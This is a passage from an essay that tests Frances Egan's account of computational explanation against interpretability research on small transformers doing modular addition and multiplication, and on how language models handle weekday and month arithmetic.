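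If 0s and 1s stand for the objects, a simple algorithm needs two intermediate variables. $B_1$ is 1 if the first two inputs match and 0 if they don't, and $B_2$ does the same for the other two. The answer is "yes" if $B_1 = B_2$.

Now take a small network whose first layer computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3).$$

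The first two units are both 0 if the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 if it doesn't. The last two treat the second pair in the same way. Later layers combine the four values into an output of 0 for "yes" or 0.01 for "no". Geiger and colleagues match $B_1$ with the first two units together, and we can test this by swapping activity between runs:

1. Run the network on the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the units are 0, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 0.01, or "no".
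2. Run it on 0, 1, 0, 0, where the first pair doesn't match, and record the first two units, which are 0 and 1.
3. Repeat the first run, but overwrite the first two units with the recorded values. The units are now 0, 1, 0, 1, and the output is 0, or "yes".
4. Make the corresponding change in the algorithm. With the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, set $B_1$ to 0. Since $B_2$ is already 0, the answer becomes "yes".

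The network and the algorithm respond alike. Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. The general condition is

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}),$$

where $L$ is the low-level system, $H$ is the algorithm and $i$ is an intervention on $L$. The function $\omega$ gives the corresponding intervention on $H$, and $\tau$ translates states of $L$ into states of $H$. In words, changing the network and translating the result has to give the same state as making the matching change in the algorithm.

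In trained networks, an algorithm's variables rarely match groups of units so directly. In a network trained on this task, researchers could match the algorithm's variables with groups of units only after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer, much as one might replace two activations with their sum and difference. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow an invertible translation of the network's variables before matching. On their definition, a system implements an algorithm, relative to some class of permitted translations, if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the translated system.

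A direction can satisfy this version of the mapping constraint. The definition is also stricter than Egan's condition for an adding machine, which relates only inputs and outputs. Geiger and colleagues regard computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, in which a computational model picks out the relevant causes. On this view, the algorithm describes the mechanism's causal structure at a higher level, so the two don't compete to explain the network.

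### When every algorithm fits

How strict the definition is depends on which translations it permits. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, by lax enough standards, every physical system computes every function. Suppose a wall passes through a thousand different microscopic states in a second, and a program passes through a thousand states as it runs. Someone could pair the wall's states with the program's in order, first with first and so on, and then say that the wall had run the program.

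Egan acknowledges that if the argument worked for her notion of computing, the planets would compute Kepler's laws after all, and she would lose her answer to the charge of mere description. The usual defence is to require that the mapping also hold for inputs the system never received and, as David Chalmers proposed, that the parts of the computation correspond to parts of the system. Some philosophers accept the conclusion instead. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, holds that implementing a computation is something an observer ascribes to a physical system, not an intrinsic property of it.

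Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a related result that stricter causal demands don't prevent. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
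- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, *any* algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network, provided that the translation can be any invertible function. The interventions may use only values that can arise from actual inputs or from other interventions of the same kind. Because of the second assumption, a sufficiently complex translation can recover the whole input from any layer, and so compute the algorithm's variables. Because of the third, there is always some activity that, when inserted, produces the output the algorithm requires.

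Sutter and colleagues keep the interpretation of inputs and outputs fixed, so a network that adds still counts as adding, and the theorem doesn't make every network compute every function. In Egan's terms, which Sutter and colleagues don't use, this fixes the function a network computes but leaves its algorithm undetermined. If translations were unrestricted, a network that met the theorem's assumptions would implement both the Clock and the Pizza, and any other procedure for modular addition that fitted into it.

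A proof that such translations exist doesn't guarantee that anyone can find them, so Sutter and colleagues trained flexible, invertible networks to act as translations. In one of their tasks, a language model has to name the person who receives something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, for example, the model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible translation, nearly all the swaps had the effect they should have if the model used that algorithm, even in models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. The translation must have supplied much of the competence that the test was supposed to find in the model.

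Restricting the translations to linear ones, such as rotations, avoids the result. In a model with 410 million parameters, linear translations came close to a perfect score only after the model had learned the task. But a linear restriction could miss cases like the small networks, trained by other researchers, that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way. Unrestricted translations, however, make the test uninformative. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

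Their results hint at an answer, since the translation did badly when tested on sentences with different names from those in its training sentences. Geiger and colleagues develop a similar idea. They accept that even a contrived translation gives a minimal kind of implementation, because it still allows control of the network. But they think an implementation explains well only when it helps predict what the system will do in new cases. Another option is to permit only translations that respect what the network's states represent. That would put content back into the theory proper, so Egan has a reason to prefer the prediction test.

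The Fourier account of the addition network is much less vulnerable than a trained translation. Researchers used linear patterns they found in the network's own weights and fitted only a few coefficients to 12,769 pairs, which leaves little room for the translation to do the addition itself. An ideal Clock would even violate the theorem's second assumption, because it maps 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 to the same point on the circle. But real networks may keep small differences between such pairs, and an unrestricted translation could use those differences.

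### Model and target

The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff objects to Egan's view even when the mapping is well tested. In his book *The Idealized Mind* (2025), he argues that she confuses the computational model with the brain it describes, because mathematical content is literally true only of the model.

Kirchhoff, in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, supports this with Marr's filter. The Laplacian of a Gaussian takes a continuous, noise-free image as input, sums over an infinite domain and has infinite precision. Neurons can do none of this. Physicists who use the ideal gas law set the forces between molecules to zero, but they don't conclude that real molecules exert none. Kirchhoff argues that we likewise shouldn't conclude from the model's usefulness that the visual system computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian.

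Egan replies in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* that a model, like a map, has features that don't stand for anything. Colours on a map may show political boundaries, or they may just make the map easier to read. So a model is true if the target has the properties "that the model attributes to it", and these needn't include every property of the equations. Kirchhoff omits that phrase when he quotes her condition, which makes the condition much easier to refute. Egan thinks Marr's model is approximately true, and says that the mapping specifies a real causal organization in the brain.

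She also argues that his reasoning would imply that even laptops don't compute, because every physical system is noisy. Maley raises the same worry in *Comments on The Idealized Mind* and extends it to ordinary physics. The total current in a parallel circuit is the sum of the currents in its branches. Summing is a mathematical operation on abstract quantities, but it would be odd to deny for that reason that the total current is the sum.

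In *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, Kirchhoff answers that a physical computer can compute the filter to any chosen finite precision, though not the exact mathematical function. He denies that this leaves the world without computers, and maintains that we have no evidence that brains compute. But if a laptop can count as computing the function by approximating it, idealization alone can't show that brains don't compute it, so Kirchhoff needs a separate argument that neural activity doesn't approximate the function. In an online exchange with Egan, he also objects that a system might be interpretable as adding without really adding. Egan asks what could be missing if the system already has the right causal organization.

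Kirchhoff says that AI systems are not his target, and he does not apply his charge to them, but it looks different when applied to software that does arithmetic. Modular addition has a finite table of sums, with no infinite domain or limits, and a network can get every sum right. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied did, as its loss shows. A single wrong answer would add at least 0.69 to the total loss, because the correct answer would have a probability of one half or less. Averaged over all 12,769 pairs, one mistake would have raised the loss to at least 5 × 10⁻⁵, over 200 times what they measured.

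The network's activations are also numbers by design. Maley points out that engineers stipulate how a computer's physical states correspond to the states of an abstract machine, and build the hardware to behave accordingly. So saying that the network multiplies matrices, to within rounding error, doesn't confuse a model with its target.

For the rotation algorithm, by contrast, researchers proposed afterwards that a pattern of activations stands for an angle. No engineer stipulated this mapping, and the cosines in it are idealizations that the network only approximates. Here people can still mistake the mathematical description for the mechanism, for example by inferring from the Clock formula's good fit that a Pizza network uses the Clock.

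## Can the mathematics be found and stated without interpreting the network?

Nanda and colleagues found the rotation algorithm by looking for waves across the input numbers 0 to 112 in their usual order. Even this order depends on an interpretation, because the network receives only tokens, and someone has to decide which number each token stands for before putting them in order. The usual order works well for a network that adds, but for about two years it misled researchers studying networks that multiply.

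### Multiplication in the wrong order

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) compared small transformers trained on different arithmetic tasks. Those trained on addition relied on a few frequencies, while those trained on multiplication used all of them about equally, so multiplication seemed to need a different and messier algorithm.

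In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a short workshop paper, Huu Danh Nguyen argues that the mess comes from the order of the inputs. Nguyen reused the addition network's design and training settings and changed only the task, which was now to multiply two numbers between 1 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The new network was trained on 30% of the pairs, memorized them by about epoch 500, and learned to answer the rest between epochs 9,000 and 14,000.

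Nguyen then reordered the inputs before looking for waves. Starting with 1 and repeatedly multiplying by 3, taking the remainder after division by 113 each time, gives 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17, 51 and so on. This sequence reaches every number from 1 to 112 exactly once before it repeats, so mathematicians call 3 a primitive root of 113. A number's discrete logarithm is its position in this sequence, counting from 0, so the discrete logarithm of 17 is 5.

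In this order the same weights looked very different. One of Nguyen's measures is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. Here it is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong in the embedding and close to 1 if a single frequency dominates.

| Measure | Usual order | Order of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | none | 4 (2, 8, 47 and 56) |
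| MLP units tuned to one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

A unit counts as tuned if more than 85% of the variation in its activity occurs at one frequency.

A researcher free to reorder 112 rows of numbers in any way could probably make some wavelike pattern appear in almost any table. But the multiplication table determines Nguyen's order, apart from the choice of primitive root, and choosing a different one of the 48 possible roots would only change the frequencies of the four peaks. So the contrast is good evidence that the network's weights reflect the structure of multiplication.

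Nguyen's paper is weaker evidence about the algorithm. Nguyen concludes that the network does the same trigonometry as the Clock, but the evidence consists entirely of wave patterns in weights and activations. Nguyen reports no ablations, in which researchers delete part of a network's activity to see whether the answers depend on it. Networks that use the Pizza also place their inputs on circles, so these patterns may not distinguish the two algorithms. Nguyen adds that follow-up experiments found sparse frequencies for ten primes between 59 and 113, and the same mechanism in about 80% of runs with different random starting weights, but describes these experiments in only a few sentences.

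### Where is the logarithm?

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which we can check by hand with a modulus of 7. The number 3 is a primitive root of 7 as well.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Two times six is 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The logarithms of 2 and 6 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and 5 is the number whose logarithm is 5. If the sum of the logarithms goes past 5, we keep the remainder after division by 6. Four times five is 20, which leaves 6. The logarithms 4 and 5 add up to 9, which leaves 3, and 3 is the logarithm of 6. In general, if $g$ is a primitive root of $p$, $a \equiv g^{\alpha}$ and $b \equiv g^{\beta}$, then

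$$a\,b \equiv g^{(\alpha+\beta) \bmod (p-1)} \pmod p.$$

The multiplication table for the numbers 1 to 6, modulo 7, is isomorphic to the addition table modulo 6, which means that renaming the entries turns one into the other. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) shows the two tables side by side as coloured grids. The addition table has neat diagonal stripes, while the multiplication table looks irregular despite having the same structure.

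A transformer that receives its inputs as tokens has no access to the names. *Grokking* (2022), which first reported the late jump in accuracy, describes its inputs as "discrete symbols with no internal structure". If someone prepared training examples for addition modulo 112 and assigned the token numbers in a suitably scrambled order, the resulting file could be identical to Nguyen's. Training on it with the same starting weights and settings would produce the same network. So neither the finished weights nor the training process determines whether this network multiplies or adds.

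On a slide rule, the logarithm is a relation between the printed numerals and the lengths, rather than an operation the wood performs. Each numeral sits at a distance from the start of its scale proportional to the ordinary logarithm of the number, so sliding one scale along another adds two lengths and thereby multiplies two numbers. If someone replaced the numerals with evenly spaced ones, sliding the same pieces of wood would add numbers instead of multiplying them.

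The transformer that Nguyen describes as reducing multiplication to addition does not convert each number into a logarithm before it adds. Its embedding gives every token a point on each circle, as in the addition network. We need the logarithm to describe this embedding only if we call a certain token "17" rather than "5".

Some results of the 2024 study are consistent with this account. Training a transformer on multiplication first helped it learn addition, and the reverse also worked, but the embeddings learned for addition did not help with multiplication. We would expect roughly this if the tasks differ mainly in where each token belongs on the circles. That explanation is incomplete, because networks with random embeddings that stayed fixed during training also learned the tasks, and their later layers had to arrange the tokens.

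How freely we can rename the inputs depends on how the network receives them. AlquBoj and colleagues also trained networks that consisted only of MLP layers. With an embedding, these learned both addition and multiplication after a delay. In another version, they supplied the two numbers directly, without an embedding, so that the number 5 was represented by an activation of 5. This version learned addition without a delay but failed to generalize on multiplication. Here the size of a number affects the calculation, so renaming 17 as 5 would change the network's input. If such a network multiplied using logarithms, it would have to compute them.

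Renaming tokens also has limits. Nguyen left out 0, which has no discrete logarithm. Zero times any number is zero, but no number behaves this way in addition modulo 112. A network trained on all 113 numbers, including 0, would therefore compute a function that no renaming turns into modular addition.

Multiplication can describe a network as truly as addition does if we can rename the numbers suitably. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds modulo 113. But if we rename each number $a$ as the remainder when $4^a$ is divided by 227, the same network multiplies modulo 227. This works because $4^a \cdot 4^b = 4^{a+b}$ and the powers of 4 repeat every 113 steps modulo 227.

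By Egan's criterion for computing a function, Nguyen's network multiplies modulo 113 and also adds modulo 112, and it does both literally, because a suitable mapping from its states to numbers exists for each (the application is not Egan's). But if the function depends on which mapping we choose, so do statements about the algorithm, and we need to know which of those statements describe the network and which describe our choice of mapping.

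### What a change of names leaves alone

Some renamings change the algorithm's description without changing the function. Suppose the modulus is 7 and we rename every number $a$ as the remainder when $3a$ is divided by 7. Then 3 becomes 2, 5 becomes 1, and 1 becomes 3. The sum $3+5 \equiv 1$ becomes $2+1 \equiv 3$, which is also correct. Every correct sum stays correct under this renaming because $3a + 3b = 3(a+b)$.

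But the frequency changes. A unit that computed $\cos(2\pi a/7)$ had frequency 1. If $a'$ is the new name for $a$, then $a \equiv 5a'$, because $5 \times 3 = 15$ leaves a remainder of 1. The same unit therefore computes

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi \cdot 5a'}{7}\right),$$

so its frequency is now 5. The token that used to be 3 sat three sevenths of the way round the circle. It is now called 2, and at frequency 5 it lies ten sevenths of a turn round, which is the same place.

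Only six of the 5,040 ways to rename seven numbers preserve addition modulo 7, namely multiplication by 1 through 6. Under any other renaming, the network computes a different function. If we raise every name by 1, for instance, it computes $a+b-1$.

The five frequencies of the main addition network, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, depend on names in the same way. If we rename each number $a$ as $14a$ modulo 113, they become 1, 54, 11, 3 and 36 (treating $k$ and $113-k$ as the same frequency). The wrong answer that was closest at frequency 14 used to be off by 8 and is now off by 1, although it is still the same token with the same logit.

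The statement that a network uses frequency 14 is partly about our labels. Every renaming that preserves addition multiplies all the frequencies by the same number, so a renaming that turns 14 into 1 also turns 42 into 3. The fact that one frequency is three times another therefore doesn't depend on the labels. If two networks have the same prime modulus and one frequency each, their frequencies differ only by a change of names, but networks with several frequencies can differ in a way that no such renaming removes.

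McCracken and colleagues use this freedom to compare units with different frequencies. For each unit, they rename the inputs so that its frequency becomes 1. At a modulus of 59, they took one unit each from a plain MLP, a Pizza network and a Clock network, and after renaming, all three units followed the same slow wave. This is good evidence that the units resemble one another. But a renaming that gives one unit a frequency of 1 usually won't do the same for other units in its network, so the result doesn't show that the three networks are the same apart from the names of their inputs.

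The modulus 112 has factors, and for that reason its frequencies have more properties that survive. The frequency tells us how many different positions on its circle the tokens can occupy:

| Nguyen's key frequency | Positions on the circle | Numbers at each position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 2 |
| 8 | 14 | 8 |
| 47 | 112 | 1 |
| 56 | 2 | 56 |

At frequency 2, every number shares its position with its negative, so 5 and 108 lie at the same point. At frequency 56, the circle only separates numbers that are squares modulo 113 from numbers that aren't. A different primitive root would change 2, 8 and 47 into other frequencies but leave the right-hand columns of the table unchanged.

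These facts lead to a prediction that Nguyen doesn't test. Of the four frequencies, only 47 distinguishes a number from its negative. If the formula for the logits is right, deleting frequency 47 should give every answer exactly the same logit as its negative, so 5 would tie with 108, for example. Deleting frequency 56 should produce no such ties. Someone who didn't know which numbers the tokens stood for could run this test, because the prediction is about which pairs of tokens tie.

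If we rename inputs and answers alike, the following remain the same under every renaming:

- all weights and activations, including the distances between tokens on each circle;
- the structure of the operation, such as which token leaves every other token unchanged and which tokens undo each other;
- the effect of every intervention, provided that we describe it in terms of tokens.

The particular number that a token stands for does not survive, and neither does the choice between "adds" and "multiplies".

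### One gate, two functions

A philosophical dispute about Egan's view concerns the same kind of choice in a much smaller device. In his comment on her 2025 book, Shagrir describes a gate, S, with two inputs and one output. Each voltage is either high or low, and the output is low only if both inputs are low:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | high |
| high | low | high |
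| low | high | high |
| low | low | low |

If high voltage stands for 1 and low voltage for 0, the gate computes OR, since its output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. If the assignment is reversed, the same gate computes AND, since its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1.

Shagrir connects the gate to an arm that has pressure sensors on the left and right of its grasping surface. In one version, contact produces a high voltage and the arm moves if the gate's output is high, so it moves if something touches either side. In another version, contact produces a low voltage and the arm moves if the output is low, so it moves only if something touches both sides. We would naturally explain the first arm by saying that its gate computes OR and the second by saying that its gate computes AND, although the gate is the same in both.

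He concludes that something outside the gate determines which function it computes, and proposes that this is the specific content of the voltages. In the OR arm, for example, a high input represents pressure on one side. If content determines the function, and content is a gloss, then computation is partly a gloss too, which would undermine Egan's claim that computational structures are as real as written texts.

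According to Shagrir, the grouping of voltages into vehicles is indeterminate too. A device might output 0 volts if neither sensor registers contact, 3 volts if one does, and 6 volts if both do. It computes OR if we group 3 with 6 as "high", and AND if we group 3 with 0 as "low".

Egan generally rejects strange mappings, such as those behind the argument that a wall runs every program, because they fail to explain anything. Shagrir points out that she can't reject his two interpretations on this ground, because each does explain something in its own arm. He also considers philosophers who leave the mapping to 0 and 1 out of the theory. He says Egan can't adopt their view, because mathematical content would then be just another gloss, and that their view leaves the grouping of voltages indeterminate anyway.

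In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, on the Brains Blog, Egan responds that the facts outside the gate are causal, not semantic. The relevant facts are which voltages the gate receives when something touches the sensors. The gate's internal organization settles how it reacts to a given voltage. These facts may support a gloss on which the gate represents pressure, but the gloss doesn't determine what the gate computes. Once we have specified how S behaves under different voltages, she says, "there is nothing indeterminate about S's computational description".

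This answer is partly convincing, because we can say that contact raises the voltage in one arm and lowers it in the other without claiming that the voltage represents anything. Shagrir considers similar answers that appeal to causal relations with nearby inputs and outputs. He objects that the indeterminacy can be extended to the whole system, so that their defenders have to appeal to the environment outside it.

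Egan's last claim is less convincing. The table of voltages is determinate, but it is the same in both cases and fits OR and AND equally well.

Even the wiring doesn't determine whether we should describe the arm in terms of OR or AND. The OR arm moves if there is contact on the left or on the right, so it stays still exactly when there is no contact on the left *and* no contact on the right. Both descriptions are correct, and we prefer the first because we usually want to know why an arm moves, not why it stays still. This is also a problem for Shagrir's proposal, because by his account low voltages in the OR arm signify the absence of pressure, and so the specific contents support a description in terms of AND as well. If neither the causes nor the contents select one function, the choice may have to depend on what the theorist wants to explain.

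Egan can accept that, since she gives mathematical content a pragmatic rationale too, and two descriptions can capture the same causal organization. On this reply, choosing between OR and AND is like choosing whether to report a weight in grams or ounces.

The reply works better for Nguyen's network than for the gate, though neither Egan nor Shagrir discusses the network. Whether we say the network multiplies modulo 113 or adds modulo 112, it combines 112 tokens according to a cyclic group, a set whose elements can all be reached by applying one of them repeatedly. It appears to do so by adding angles on four circles. This description is still well-understood mathematics, which includes the proof that the correct answer gets the highest logit and predicts the ties that should follow if someone deletes frequency 47. By contrast, removing the choice of names from the gate leaves very little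 except the four rows of the voltage table.

Shagrir's dilemma is less severe for the network than he suggests, because a theory can leave open which numbers the tokens stand for and still contain plenty of mathematics. But this complicates Egan's account. She describes function-theoretic explanation as naming the function that a mechanism computes, and here the choice between two familiar names depends on the audience. People who type "2" and "6" and read off "5" need to be told that the network multiplies modulo 7, because that connects the mechanism with the question they started from. Egan gives much the same reason for adding a gloss in terms of edges. The mathematical structure belongs in the theory proper, but the particular numbers look more like part of the gloss.

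Shagrir complains that Egan has yet to explain how she would treat cases of indeterminacy. In her brief reply, Egan doesn't consider treating descriptions of a device as equivalent when they differ only in the names they use. A set of commentaries in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, expected in the last quarter of 2026, may add to this discussion. Aizawa (2025) announced it in *CfP for a Symposium on Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*. The invited commentators include Mark Sprevak, whose work Shagrir cites for the gate example.

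### Finding the vehicles

Shagrir's argument is about what a device computes once we know its parts. Mace and Roskies raise the earlier problem of how to identify the parts that carry the content. In neuroscience, they say, these parts, or vehicles, "do not come pre-packaged". Researchers look for a neural signal that varies with something in the experiment, such as the appearance of a cue or a feature of an image. They provisionally assume that the signal represents that thing and propose a computation that uses it. They then revise their hypotheses about the signal, its content and the computation together. A researcher may start by counting how often one cell fires and end up studying the timing of its spikes, or the joint activity of a population of cells.

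Mace and Roskies think content plays too large a part in this process to lie outside the theory. They accept that a finished theory might describe the neural tissue in purely causal language, but they consider it a "verbal maneuver" to separate that theory from the work that led to it. They suspect that Egan will have to give up half of her view and accept either that vehicles depend on the researchers' purposes, just as contents do, or that both are real.

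In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, on Brains Blog, Egan answers that they confuse an experimental variable with content. It is an objective fact, usually a causal one, that a cell's activity varies with the edges in an image, and she includes such facts in the theory proper. They help determine what content a theorist assigns, but they aren't themselves content. She agrees that researchers often begin with a provisional label, which they may revise once they know which structures respond and to what exactly. But helping someone discover a structure doesn't make a label an essential property of the structure or part of the resulting theory. Theorists also want their theories to hold in places where the original label would make no sense.

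The multiplication network is a clean test of this exchange, although none of the participants mentions it. At first it seems to support Mace and Roskies' view. None of the 512 units appeared to be tuned to a frequency when Nguyen looked for waves in the usual order, but 496 did when Nguyen used the order of the logarithms. The activations were the same both times. Only the variable that Nguyen expected the units to follow had changed, and without the right one there seemed to be no vehicles to find.

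But that variable was the discrete logarithm of a number, which is mathematical content in Egan's sense, and researchers found it without the help of cognitive content such as edges or places. So the case supports the claim that researchers need interpretation to find vehicles, but it gives no reason to move cognitive content into the theory proper. A defender of Mace and Roskies would have to add that Egan gives mathematical content a pragmatic rationale, so the vehicles depend on a pragmatic choice even here.

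To see how much the discovery depended on interpretation, suppose a colleague hides the names of the tokens in a network that multiplies modulo 7. A researcher sees only six symbols, A to F, and can run the network on any pair.

1. She runs all 36 pairs and records the answers.
2. She finds that A combined with any symbol gives that symbol, so A leaves everything unchanged.
3. She picks another symbol, B, and combines it with itself repeatedly. B with B gives D, and D with B gives A. The sequence has returned to A after three steps and has missed half of the symbols.
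4. She tries C and gets A, C, B, F, D, E, and then A again. This sequence includes every symbol.
5. She uses this order to look for waves in the embedding.

If the hidden names of A to F are 1 to 6, her order is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, the order of the discrete logarithms. She found it without knowing that the symbols stand for numbers. Starting from E would have given her the same circle in the opposite direction, and the waves would have been just as clear.

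She did assume that the symbols were inputs and answers, and she guessed that it would be worth looking for waves in an order derived from the table. But she didn't need to give the symbols any meaning beyond their roles in the table. This supports Egan's distinction between how someone finds a theory and the claims in the theory, because here we can reach the same result with or without an interpretation.

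The procedure requires running every input, so it offers little help to a neuroscientist, who can't show an animal every possible scene. Mace and Roskies may well be right that nobody could find the vehicles in a brain without provisional contents. Egan's reply is compatible with this, because it requires only that the finished theory not depend on those contents. Neither side has given a worked example to show whether that is possible for a brain.

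Egan's distinction doesn't address another version of their worry, because that version concerns the finished theory. We can write any pattern over 112 tokens exactly as a sum of waves, whether we put the tokens in their usual order or in the order of their logarithms. Both descriptions of the embedding are correct, but the usual order needs more than fifty frequencies and the order of the logarithms needs about four. If the description with fewer frequencies is merely shorter, realism about these vehicles looks doubtful, because what counts as short depends on the notation we choose.

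Interventions could settle whether the multiplication network works with four circles. If it does, removing one circle should confuse particular pairs of tokens, as in the case of frequency 47, while removing one of the fifty waves in the usual order should do slight damage everywhere. That causal difference would justify treating the four circles the way Egan treats genes, as structures that researchers group together because of what they do. Nanda and colleagues ran tests like this on the addition network. Until someone runs them on the multiplication network, the claim that the circles are its vehicles remains a well-supported hypothesis.

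Wolfgang, the reader who questioned Egan in the comments on her précis, argued that interpretation begins even before a theorist looks for correlations. He said that calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" or a "cognitive capacity" is already an interpretation, because one could describe the same processes in a frog purely in terms of physiology, chemistry or heat.

Egan replies that an intentional starting point doesn't make the theory itself intentional. This is easy to defend for the arithmetic networks, because we can describe even the behavior we want to explain without intentional vocabulary. *Grokking* presents the task as filling in the blank squares of a table of symbols, and a researcher can ask how the network fills them in without saying that it knows, judges or recognizes anything. The choice to study the table rather than the heat of the processor still reflects the researcher's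 interests, but choosing what to study doesn't assign it a content. It is harder to say what needs explaining about the frog without mentioning prey.

Another critic, a commenter whom Egan addresses as Dennis, granted part of her case, but only for computers. He wrote under Brains Blog's *Symposium*, the page that introduces the discussion of her book, that the same digital state can represent different things or nothing, because what it represents may depend on what its operator intends. He saw no evidence that this is true of a neural state, whose connections to the senses come from one person's experience and education. Egan answered that states, as science and ordinary practice individuate them, could have had other contents if the pragmatic considerations had been different. Dennis's contrast does fit the renaming of tokens. We can freely swap the names in Nguyen's network because its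 tokens don't come from sensors and its answers don't move muscles.

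## What changes when the same arithmetic serves a task about the world?

A network that adds modulo 113 is an easy case for Egan. Its task is already mathematical, so once researchers have described the function it computes, no gloss is needed to connect that function to the task. Vision does need a gloss, to connect the Laplacian of a Gaussian to seeing edges. The addition networks show that mathematics can explain a mathematical ability, but this is only weak evidence against the view that labels like "Tuesday" help explain what a network does.

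A fairer test needs a mechanism whose mathematics researchers understand but whose task is about something other than mathematics. Language models use such a mechanism to answer questions like "What day is four days after Saturday?" The question has the structure of addition modulo 7, but the person asking wants to know about days.

### A circle of weekdays

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for structures that need more than one direction. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and grouped similar directions. In both models, one group formed a circle with the days of the week in order, and another did the same for the months.

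They then asked three models 49 questions about weekdays ("Two days from Monday is") and 144 about months.

| Model | Weekdays, of 49 | Months, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing among seven days would get about 7 of the 49 right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task. A circle in the activations therefore doesn't show that a model calculates with it.

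Engels and colleagues tested this in the two larger models by intervening on the activations. They trained a probe, a linear map, to read a position on the circle from the activation at the weekday's token. In a prompt about Monday, they could then move the position to Friday's and replace the rest of that activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the model toward the answer for Friday almost as much as inserting the whole activation from a prompt about Friday. In Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and concluded that the angle encodes the day.

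This is strong evidence that later layers get the day mentioned in the prompt from the circle, but it doesn't show what they do with that information. They might rotate the point by two sevenths of a turn, as the Clock algorithm would, or they might convert the day into a number and add 2. Engels and colleagues describe the task as modular addition, but both models failed when asked directly for 5 + 3 modulo 7.

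### How language models add ordinary numbers

The conversion into numbers would be useful only if the models had a way to add them. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They propose that each model represents a number $a$ by a straight line combined with several circles:

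$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

The matrix $C$ maps these nine values into activation space, and the periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. A circle's period is the number of steps in a full turn, so numbers with the same last digit share a position on the circle with period 10. To add 27 and 35, a model can add the angles on each circle. The resulting positions indicate an even number on the circle with period 2, a last digit of 2 on the circle with period 10, and 62 on the circle with period 100. Ordinary addition would then consist largely of several modular additions.

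Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation at that number with what the helix predicts for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a fitted polynomial. The helix was less successful at dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 or solving a simple equation. A fit using the directions of greatest variation did better on those tasks, so the models probably store more about numbers than the helix captures.

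Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock, mainly because a helix for $a+b$ appears at the last position before the answer. But the Pizza also produces cosines of $a+b$, so the helix is better evidence of what the models compute than of how they compute it.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) gives a very different account, in which a model does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of neurons that each follow simple rules. One neuron in layer 30, for example, most strongly promotes numerals such as 5, 05 and 005, and one of the rules assigned to it is that the result lies between 4 and 6. If this account is right, a theory of the model's arithmetic would have to list many small rules instead of an algorithm. The rules would still be about numbers, so they would not support labels about days.

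### Six months after August is fourteen

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers calendar questions by adding numbers, not by rotating around the circle of months or weekdays. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February.

They first located the calculation by swapping activity between prompts within small linear subspaces, an application of causal abstraction. Just before the MLP layer at layer 18, they could change the starting day or month separately from the number of steps. After that layer, they could separate the two much less cleanly, but they could change the answer. A probe couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs.

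They then swapped activity between different tasks:

1. They ran the model on "6+8=" and inserted the relevant part of its activity into a question about months. The model tended to answer "February". Swaps from addition had the predicted effect at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months they were about as accurate as the model normally is.
2. They inserted activity from "six months after August" into an addition problem. The model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both, swaps from months had the predicted effect in over 60% of cases and never made the model name a month.
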